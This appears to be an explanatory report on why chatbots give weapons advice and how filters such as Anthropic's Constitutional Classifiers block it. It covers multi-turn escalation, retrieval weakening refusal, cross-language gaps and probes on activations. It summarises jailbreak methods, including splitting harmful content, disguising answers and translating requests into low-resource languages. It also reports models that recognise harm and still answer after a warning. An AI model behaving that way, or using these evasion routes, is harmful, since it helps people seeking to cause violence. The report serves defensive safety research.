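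Most classifiers work on single turns and cannot use earlier ones, according to *Conf-Guard* (2026), which proposes a detector for longer conversations. The chatbot's own model receives the earlier turns as long as they fit in its input, but it can still fail to act on them if its refusals depend mainly on how harmful a request looks. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), for example, a model refused only about 17% of requests when the harm lay in the user's intent, even at the highest severity.

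Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MTMCS-Bench*, built three-turn conversations much like the invented one. In one of their two designs, the user states a harmful aim in the first message and then asks two questions that look innocent. A harmless version changes only the first message, so the model should answer the same two questions. The researchers asked each model to choose which of four descriptions matched the user's intent. Separately, another model graded each tested model's replies from 1 to 5, for safety in the harmful version and for helpfulness in the harmless one. The table gives results for five of the 15 models.

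| Model | Picked the harmful intent | Safety of replies | Helpfulness to the harmless twin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT 5.2 | 94% | 4.50 | 4.15 |
| GPT 5-mini | 77% | 4.22 | 3.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88% | 2.85 | 3.65 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 80% | 2.27 | 3.19 |

GPT 4.1 identified the harmful intent more often than GPT 5-mini but replied much less safely. A model can evidently identify a user's intent when asked to, but fail to use it when replying. Claude Opus 4.5 was cautious in the harmful version but gave the least help in the harmless one. The conversations concerned everyday scenes, so the scores rank models on a general skill and don't measure how often they give weapons advice.

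Most models did worse in the other design, where the conversation starts innocently and the harmful aim emerges later. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) also found that three models were much more compliant when a simulated user pursued a harmful aim over several turns than when the user stated it all at once. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* (2026) reports that chatbots in the CCDH test also often became more dangerous as conversations went on.

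Models may also become less safe as a conversation gets longer. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), simulated users kept pressing models for harmful answers. Nearly all responses were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh level of the conversation. Safety did not recover when more of the user's messages looked harmless, which suggests that earlier requests and concessions were still influencing the model. According to the paper, this accumulated context may not be the only cause, because users may still pursue the harmful aim indirectly through messages that look harmless.

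OpenAI has since trained ChatGPT to connect such signals. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests on harm to others, safe responses improved by 16% in long single conversations. Across separate conversations, they improved by 52% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If "16%" is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 50% to 58%, which leaves 42% of responses unsafe, or from 80% to about 93%, which leaves about 7%.

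### Answers built from retrieved pages

A chatbot with web search finds pages related to the question, adds their text to the model's input and has the model answer from them. Researchers call the general method retrieval-augmented generation. The pages can supply facts that the model never learned, and asking the model to summarise them may also make it less likely to refuse.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight of the models were markedly less safe with the paragraphs. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

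Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of that rise. The researchers judged 94.7% of the retrieved sets safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with safe sets and 31.5% with unsafe ones, which together give the overall rate:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%.

Removing every unsafe set of documents would therefore have lowered the rate only to 7.9%. In the answers An and colleagues examined, models put harmless information to harmful use or added their own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training fails to carry over because summarising sources differs too much from the situations it covered, a problem known as mismatched generalisation. The effect varied widely between models. With safe documents, GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

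*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) later separated the possible causes by testing five small open models under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Documents with the answer made every model more harmful. The share of harmful questions answered correctly rose from 15.9% to 82.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 6.4% to 41.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models behaved most safely with random documents, so extra text alone does not weaken refusal.

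The two studies found different effects from safe but relevant documents. In the later one, these documents clearly increased harmful answers from Qwen and slightly increased them from Phi-4, but the other three models stayed near or below their usual rates. One possible reason for the difference is that An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two automatic judges agreed, so some "safe" documents may have contained part of an answer.

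Among conventional weapons, the later benchmark has a category for explosives but none for guns. Explosives were among the subjects where documents containing the answer increased harm most, as were chemical and radiological weapons (both CBRN), though the radiological result is based on only seven questions.

There is good evidence that a model is less likely to refuse when it is given a page containing the answer, but the evidence for other pages is mixed. Both studies used Wikipedia and tested models on their own, while a commercial chatbot searches the open web and may filter what it finds. Perplexity, which is built around web search, assisted in every response in the CCDH test, but that result alone does not show that search was the cause.

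### A warning followed by the answer

Some answers express concern and then give the user what they asked for, as Copilot did with rifles in the CCDH test. *HarmThoughts* (2026), which classifies harmful steps in models' written reasoning, uses the term "performative safety" for cases where the model treats the content as harmful but decides to answer anyway with a warning.

*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often models correctly described a harm and still gave guidance that would further it. The rate was 4% for human trafficking and 79% for surveillance. Weapons were not among its seven subjects, and the rates vary too widely to support an estimate for weapons.

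Opening with a warning doesn't make a model much less likely to give the advice, and the findings of Qi and colleagues suggest why. In the text that models learn from, instructions usually don't follow a refusal, but they often follow a warning such as "be careful", as in a power tool manual. This explanation is an inference, since Qi and colleagues tested refusal phrases, not warnings.

Warnings can also mislead graders. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that automatic judges had passed some accurate answers to harmful questions as harmless, including some labelled as being for educational purposes only. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a test of models in Bengali, has the grader judge an answer by its details when it opens with a refusal but then gives usable information. This rule also matters when the details are harmless. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe part of a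 request and answer the rest cautiously, so a warning followed by harmless information may be what the developer intended.

### Recognising harm and refusing are separate steps

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They compared activations at the end of the user's instruction with those at the end of the fixed markers that the software adds after it. At the earlier point, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the later point, they clustered by whether the model refused, so harmful requests that the model accepted fell among the harmless ones.

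The researchers then computed a refusal direction and a "harmfulness direction", which is the average activations for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request could make the model refuse it, so they told the two apart by asking the model whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed its reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left the reply as "No".

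That experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect. One weakness, raised in the comments on their forum post, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, is that "No" is both the correct answer about a harmless request and a word of refusal. The researchers replied that their refusal direction may mainly produce the words of a refusal rather than a deeper decision to decline.

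Some jailbreaks also weakened the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal, and retraining a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, likewise found that harm can often still be detected inside a model that fails to refuse in another language.

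*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in several models that write out their reasoning before answering, the refusal signal stayed strong during the reasoning but dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. This could produce reasoning full of concern followed by an answer that still gives the advice.

All this evidence comes from models whose activations researchers can inspect, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests on ChatGPT or Claude. The evidence also covers only some failures. At turn 4 of the invented conversation, a model might detect the danger and answer anyway, or it might treat the question as an ordinary shopping question and detect no danger. *HARC* (2026) proposes training that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together. That could help in the first case, but in the second there would be no harmfulness signal to trigger the refusal.

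## How do filters that read the conversation work?

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge of weapons in place, and a model can detect harm in a request and still answer it. A filter judges the conversation separately, so it can block an answer that the model would otherwise give. The best documented example is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to keep information about CBRN weapons out of Claude's answers. Anthropic published the first version in early 2025 and one that needs much less compute in January 2026.

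The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules in ordinary language for what the filter should block and allow. The developers turn these rules into examples, which they use to train the filter.

### From written rules to a trained filter

Sharma and colleagues had language models write most of the training examples for the 2025 version. The process had five steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful writes requests that fall under each rule. It then writes a harmful and a harmless answer to each request.
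2. Another model removes examples in which the first model refused by accident.
3. The developers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, adding system instructions and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model that has descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new attacks, including long ones and ones that unfold over several turns.
5. The developers add a large pool of harmless requests and answers, which they collect from contractors and not from customers' chats.

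A rewritten example keeps its original label. A harmful request is still harmful after translation into French, so the filter learns to classify both versions the same way. Developers can also update the filter quickly by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining it.

Sharma and colleagues trained two language models this way, one to filter requests and one to filter answers. The request filter receives the whole request inside a template that describes the task, and it predicts a verdict as its next token. They also trained it on requests that set up a code for the answer, because the answer filter would not have the key.

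At each token, the answer filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimates at the first four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.6, the system stops the answer at the third token, so the lower fourth estimate makes no difference. To match this, the developers gradually changed the training target from each separate estimate to the highest estimate so far. Training then penalizes the filter for a brief false alarm throughout the rest of the answer, which is the part a user would lose in practice.

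The thresholds determine how strict the system is. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two filters and chose the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within fixed limits on false alarms. Under one limit, the false alarm rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

Researchers tested how much each layer contributed by running different set-ups on a sample of prompts that people had written to attack a prototype. A model with no safeguards gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and refusal training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding the request filter lowered it to 2%, and adding the answer filter as well lowered it to 0.5%. The rate for the unguarded model was probably low because many attackers had changed their questions so much that the answers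 were no longer harmful.

### Attacks on the 2025 version, and its costs

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the prototype, a practice known as red-teaming. The 183 active participants tried to get it to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave.

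The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, far too much for a public product. The refusal and computing figures usually quoted for the 2025 version come from a later system, which covered only chemical weapons. That system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 in 5,000 conversations, and Sharma and colleagues reported that it was not statistically significant.

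The researchers tested the later system, which had the low refusal rate, with automatically generated attacks. The earlier system was the one that withstood thousands of hours of human effort, so neither system had shown both strengths.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to get a guarded system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got an answer to at least one question spent a combined 3,700 hours or so trying. Nobody got all eight answered in the first five days, but four people had by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

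The demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have fixed a weakness after detecting it. Even so, the result showed that a determined outsider could defeat this kind of filter within days.

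### Why one filter replaced two

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two general weaknesses in the older design. Some attacks split harmful content into pieces that looked harmless, and the request filter checked them before the model had put them together. Others disguised the answer so that it made sense only next to the request, which the answer filter did not have.

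An exchange classifier evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It first checks the request by itself. Once the model starts to answer, it checks again after each new batch of tokens, with the earlier text as context. Processing the whole conversation again for every batch would be slow, so the software stores the earlier computations and reuses them. Researchers found that their existing request filter could do this job without special training.

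The same design would suit the invented conversation in which a man threatens a former colleague and later asks which of two weapons the chatbot would pick, because the filter would receive the threat and the answer together. But Anthropic trained its exchange classifier on rules about CBRN weapons, so it was not trained to flag that conversation.

Red-teamers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt against the exchange classifier as against the older pair of filters. The two systems guarded different Claude models, but the researchers think this had little effect because the filters determine most of the system's resistance. The older design had used a small model to check answers, and the exchange classifier used a larger one, which increased the computing needed for the filters by about 50%.

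### Saving the larger filter for suspicious exchanges

Nearly all chatbot conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large filter on all of them wastes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues therefore arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger one, which decides whether to block them.

To work out the cost, let running the larger filter on all traffic cost 1. If the small filter costs *c* on the same scale and passes on a share *r* of the traffic, the cascade costs

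*c* + *r*.

The small filter in this system cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total is

0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43,

or 43% of the cost of running the larger filter on everything. The small filter accounts for 0.33 ÷ 0.43, or about 77%, of that total. Passing on less traffic would therefore save little. Even if the small filter passed on nothing, the cost would fall only from 0.43 to 0.33. A large further saving would need a cheaper first check.

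A false alarm from the small filter costs some computing but does not block anyone, so the developers can set its threshold low. A harmful exchange that it misses is a more serious error, because the larger filter never receives it. If the small filter caught 98% of harmful exchanges and the larger one caught 95% of those, the cascade would catch

0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93,

or 93%, less than either filter's own rate. For this reason Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that the small filter flagged the vast majority of examples from earlier red-teaming.

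The single exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the complete system. The cascade accounts for only part of the saving, since an updated version of the larger filter cut compute about threefold by itself. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, compared with 1 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 2.3 in the simple calculation. The simple calculation uses rounded figures and ignores any overhead from running two filters, which may explain the difference.

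In Anthropic's paid red-teaming programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, meaning one that gets it to answer every question about CBRN weapons in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Such a programme can therefore miss attacks that other people can find.

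### Checking the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of the text. The chatbot's model already computes these numbers while it processes the conversation, so a probe adds very little computation. A probe can also detect signs of harm that the model itself fails to act on.

At each token, the probe calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)).

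The symbols have these meanings:

- *a* is the list of activations at the current token. Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer of the model, meaning every stage of its computation.
- *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, which the probe learns in training. A positive weight means that a higher activation is evidence of harm, and a negative weight means the opposite.
- *w* · *a* is the weighted sum: each activation times its weight, all added together.
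- *b* is a constant, also learned in training, that shifts every score up or down.
- *z* is the resulting score, *w* · *a* + *b*, which can be any number.
- σ is the sigmoid function, which converts the score to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and e is the constant 2.718….
- *p* is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

Take an invented model with only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5. If the weights are 1, 0.5 and −2 and *b* is −1, the score is

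(1 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) + (−2 × 0.5) − 1 = −0.5,

and σ(−0.5) is about 0.38.

A real probe does the same with far more numbers. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. The probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

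#### Why the probe averages its scores

Scores can jump at a single token, such as a chemical's name in a history lesson, and one jump would be enough to cut off a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore average each token's score with those of the 15 tokens before it, then apply the sigmoid to the average.

Suppose that 15 of the 16 scores are −4 and one is 6. By itself, the spike would give a probability of more than 0.99. The average score is

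(15 × −4 + 6) ÷ 16 ≈ −3.4,

which gives a probability of about 0.03. If all 16 scores were 2, the average would also be 2 and the probability about 0.88. Averaging thus gives more importance to steady evidence than to a single extreme value.

A window of about 16 tokens worked best in the researchers' tests. Much shorter windows left too many spikes, and much longer ones probably diluted short harmful passages. On live conversations, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so the software has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

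#### Learning where the harm begins

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, which creates another problem. If two exchanges have the same harmless opening but only one later turns harmful, standard training would label the opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other. The probe would then learn to assign a probability of harm near 0.5 to text that contains no harm.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving tokens unequal weight in training. The weight of the token at position *t* is

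e^(*z̄*ₜ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ e^(*z̄* ÷ τ),

where *z̄*ₜ is the averaged score at that position and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. The constant τ controls how strongly the training concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1. With only two positions, scoring −4 and 2, the weights would be about 0.2% and 99.8%.

In a harmful exchange, the training therefore gives the most weight to the passage where the probe finds the strongest evidence of harm, and very little to the innocent opening. In a harmless exchange, it heavily penalises the probe's most confident false alarm. The weighting and the averaging each improved the probe on their own, and using both worked best.

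#### Combining the probe with a separate filter

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming on CBRN questions. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against it, a lower rate than the small filter's from the first cascade and slightly higher than the larger one's. The attackers wrote those prompts without knowing about the probe, so the test does not show how well it would resist attacks designed against it. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did.

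Combining the probe with the larger filter worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. Combining the two separate filters helped less, because their outputs were more alike. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's activations than its final answer. This is plausible, but the probe's good results on saved attacks do not prove it.

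Only someone with access to a model's activations can run a probe on it, and a probe's weights fit the activations of one model. A business that uses Claude over the internet cannot build its own probe, but it can add a separate filter that works on the text.

### The complete 2026 system

The final system puts the probe first and a separate filter, trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, second. While Claude writes an answer, the probe scores every token. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the separate filter and combines the two scores:

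*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(filter).

Suppose the probe's score is 2 and the filter's is −3. The combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the filter's stronger evidence that the exchange is harmless outweighs the probe's evidence that it is harmful.

In a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the separate filter. The probe uses almost no compute, so the cascade formula gives a total of roughly 0.055 times the compute needed to run the separate filter on everything. The first cascade used 0.43 times that compute, or 7.8 times as much as the probe version. Cunningham and colleagues report a reduction of about eight times, in line with the formula.

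Their measurements for the four systems are below. The cost column sets their own version of the older two-filter design at 100.

| System | Computing cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate request and answer filters | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

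Anthropic says the final system would add roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic. That fits the table. If the older filters added 23.7%, as they did in 2025, 3.5% of that would be about 0.8%.

#### What the 0.05% means

The trial, which ran through December 2025, was a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real traffic without affecting what users receive. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Out of a million queries, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second check, and the system would flag about 500 of those and let the other 99% through.

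Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas the paper counts all flagged queries in production traffic, including any that were harmful. The false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, because almost all traffic is harmless. But the filter's precision could be almost any value, since five of those 500 flagged queries might be dangerous, or 400 of them might be.

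The announcement also says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. The 2025 figure came from a system with different rules and was measured on a small sample. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the researchers' own version of the older design, shown in the table. The final system refused slightly more than the two systems developed just before it, so its main advantage over them was that it used less computation.

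An average error rate over all traffic is also a poor guide to the rate for chemists and other specialists. The 2025 filters, for instance, made far more mistakes on chemistry conversations than on ordinary traffic.

#### What the red-teaming found

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to get the final system to answer eight questions about CBRN weapons. Nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though one attack succeeded on more than five.

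This is good evidence that the final system is hard to defeat. But outside experts found fully universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade after the bounty programme had produced none. The same could happen with the final system, especially if attackers have more time or better tools.

Software errors can defeat a good filter too. When outsiders attacked the prototype of the first version, a bug let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer filter had flagged harmful content. Cunningham and colleagues also report that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks, so developers have to test the whole product as well as the classifier.

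The rules, training examples and attack questions behind these results all concerned CBRN weapons, so the results don't measure how often a similar filter would miss advice about guns.

### Filters on the leading models of late 2026

Anthropic still uses classifiers of this kind. Its filters for blocking chemical and biological weapons content run on all its recent frontier models, according to its documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters for a much broader range of biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for attempts to copy the model.

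In Anthropic's own apps, most of the new filters sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of refusing them, and notified the user. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and admitted that the filters would catch harmless requests. The gap between that rate and the earlier system's 0.05% gives some idea of how much more often a filter triggers when it covers most of a science instead of a list of weapons topics, though the two rates use different units and cover different subjects.

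Two months later the company narrowed the biology filter. It rewrote the rules with advice from experts, described the harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the filter. The change reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The filter still covered professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology. It also kept a safety margin, blocking some requests that were probably harmless as a precaution.

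Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has filters for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that most apps send flagged biology requests to Opus 5, while developers who connect to the model directly must set this up themselves. According to Anthropic's help pages on billing, a filter can act before the answer begins or partway through it.

These filters protect only the conversations they run on. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The red-teaming results do not apply to those chats.

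OpenAI has also used a two-stage filter. Cunningham and colleagues write that a fast classifier first identifies the topic, which for GPT-5 meant deciding whether a conversation was about biology. A second classifier that uses more compute then examines the conversations the first one flags. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a harmful exchange instead of a subject, so it can ignore ordinary biology homework. A topic check may be harder to evade, because an attacker has to hide the whole subject, but it sends more innocent conversations to the second stage when the subject is popular.

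OpenAI links such safeguards to a model's abilities. When it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI said it was treating the system as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which activated the matching protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This is a form of refusal training rather than a separate filter, because it changes the model's own refusals. OpenAI also says that Astra, when working as an agent, handles requests for help planning a violent attack more safely than its predecessor.

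### What is known about guns, knives and explosives

The subjects Anthropic lists for Fable 5.2's filters do not include conventional weapons. Such a filter may still exist, since a company may not disclose every filter it runs. Details can help attackers.

Anthropic does look for this kind of misuse in other ways. Anthropic (2026) lists conventional weapons development among the seven areas where its investigators disrupted malicious operations between December 2025 and August 2026.

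Anthropic also tests how its models respond to requests about targeted violence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time by itself and 99.53% of the time with the system instructions from Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic ran these tests without production safeguards "such as real-time probes", so the results reflect refusal training and system instructions. Its description of the tests does not specify which subjects the probes cover.

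Developers could apply the same method to conventional weapons by writing new rules and training on examples generated from them. These rules would be harder to write than those for chemical weapons because they would have to describe signs of intent as well as forbidden topics. The first stage might also send more conversations to the second, which would take more compute. If the first stage is a probe that uses almost no compute, sending on 20% of conversations instead of 5.5% would nearly quadruple the compute used by the whole cascade.

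Switching to an older, weaker model would not solve the problem either. That works for advanced biology because the weaker model can provide less information about the subject. Facts about common guns are so widespread that the weaker model could probably provide them too, so a filter for weapons advice would have to block the answer or send the request to a model that reliably declines it.

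## Why do models refuse less in some languages?

A chatbot that reliably declines a request in English may answer the same request in Khmer or Yoruba. In 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies). This gap is in the model's own refusals, but separate filters can also work less well in some languages.

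### Refusals in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues measured the gap in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Developers rarely publish how much text in each language they trained their models on, so the researchers used each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as a stand-in. A high-resource language makes up more than 1% of the archive, a medium-resource language 0.1% to 1%, and a low-resource language less than 0.1%. The six low-resource languages studied were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

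The researchers gave every model the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language, using Google Translate for the versions in other languages. GPT-4o-mini then judged which answers were refusals.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Harmless requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
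| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The models differed greatly even in the same language. Gemma refused 86% of harmful requests in Swahili, and Qwen refused 23%, so a model can refuse most harmful requests even in a language with little web text. Refusals can also be weak in a high-resource language. Llama refused 93% of harmful requests in English but only 57% in Japanese.

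A refusal rate for harmful requests is hard to interpret without the rate for harmless ones. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Aziz and colleagues therefore measure selectivity, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. Qwen's selectivity was 3.7 points in Yoruba, compared with 89.1 in English.

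With the rate down to 43.9%, some answers in the other 56.1% of cases may have been wrong or unintelligible rather than dangerously helpful. Machine translation may also have made some requests less clear. When the researchers translated the harmful requests back into English, their similarity to the originals was 88 to 94 out of 100 for the low-resource languages and 93 to 96 for the high-resource ones. The rates also combine all kinds of harm, so the gap for weapons advice alone could be larger or smaller.

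### Does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway, as some models do in English. The answer looks the same in both cases, but in the first the model needs to learn more Khmer, while in the second it may need only a better link between recognising harm and refusing.

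Earlier studies mostly blamed weak understanding. Aziz and colleagues tested this by giving each request a harmfulness score, which they calculated from the model's activations:

*v* = (*m*(harmful) − *m*(harmless)) ÷ ‖*m*(harmful) − *m*(harmless)‖

*s* = *h* · *v*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *m*(harmful) and *m*(harmless) are the average activations for known harmful and harmless requests, at the last token and at one middle layer of the model.
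- *v* is the harmfulness direction, scaled to a length of 1. The double bars denote the length of the difference.
- *h* is the list of activations for the request to be scored.
- *s* is the harmfulness score, which is the projection of *h* on *v*: how far the request lies along the line from harmless to harmful.

In an invented model with only two activations, let the harmful average be (5, 1) and the harmless average (1, −2). The difference is (4, 3), which has a length of 5, so *v* is (0.8, 0.6). A new request with activations (3, 2) scores

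0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6.

The harmful average scores 4.6 and the harmless average −0.4, so the new request looks harmful.

The researchers computed *v* from the ten high-resource languages only and then used it to score requests in the other 13. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the models did not represent harm in those languages, the scores of the two groups would have overlapped almost completely. The scores separated the groups well even in several cases where the model seldom refused.

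In all three models, the harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages. This could explain why the models refuse less often in those languages, if models refuse only when the harm signal is strong.

To check whether the model uses this information, the researchers added the harmfulness direction to its activations. Refusals in low-resource languages rose, but raising them took a larger addition than in high-resource languages. The signal can therefore influence refusals, and its weakness accounts for some of the failures, but not all, because the model still answered some harmful requests after the addition.

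### How a shifted score leads to missed refusals

The invented scores below show how two groups can remain separate while a threshold stops working.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Low-resource language | 2.5, 3, 4, 4.5, 5.5 | −1, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 |

Suppose a developer has only the English scores and sets the threshold at 5, halfway between the two groups. This threshold sorts all ten English requests correctly. In the low-resource language, it catches only the harmful request that scores 5.5, so recall falls from 100% to 20%. Yet every harmful request in that language scores higher than every harmless one, and any threshold between 1.5 and 2.5 would sort them perfectly.

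The developer could find such a threshold by taking the midpoint between the scores of one harmful and one harmless local example. If the harmful example scores 3 and the harmless one scores 1, the threshold is 2, which catches all five harmful requests and flags no harmless ones. If they score 5.5 and 1.5 instead, the threshold is 3.5, which misses two of the five. Using a few more examples makes such an unlucky result less likely.

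Real groups overlap, so no threshold sorts them perfectly. A chatbot's own refusals also don't depend on one explicit threshold. But Aziz and colleagues found the same pattern when they built a classifier on the harmfulness score. Thresholds from high-resource languages often worked poorly for low-resource ones, and adding one or two examples of each kind from the low-resource language often improved the thresholds.

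### Repairing refusals with a few local examples

Aziz and colleagues turned this finding into a repair that works while the model is running and leaves its weights unchanged:

1. A small classifier reads ten harmfulness directions, learned from the high-resource languages, instead of one.
2. The researchers add 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the local language to its training data and set its threshold.
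3. When the classifier labels a request harmful, the software adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations, which makes a refusal more likely. When the label is harmless, the software tries to prevent a needless refusal.

The table gives average selectivity in the six low-resource languages, in percentage points.

| Model | Unmodified | Repair without local examples | Repair with local examples |
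|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the local examples, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests on average, up from 43.9%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 12.7%. Average selectivity was 54.5, against 33.6 for the better of two earlier methods with the same examples. The repair slowed the models by only 0.7% to 2.2%. The local examples matter because without them, the repair made Llama less selective than before.

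The models still failed to refuse about a third of the harmful requests, but for different reasons. Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures were requests that the classifier had labelled harmless, so a better classifier would fix most of them. It would not fix about two thirds of Qwen's, which came after the classifier had correctly labelled the request harmful and the software had added the direction. In Amharic, for instance, the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful requests, but Qwen still failed to refuse 52.1% of all harmful requests despite a correct label and the added direction.

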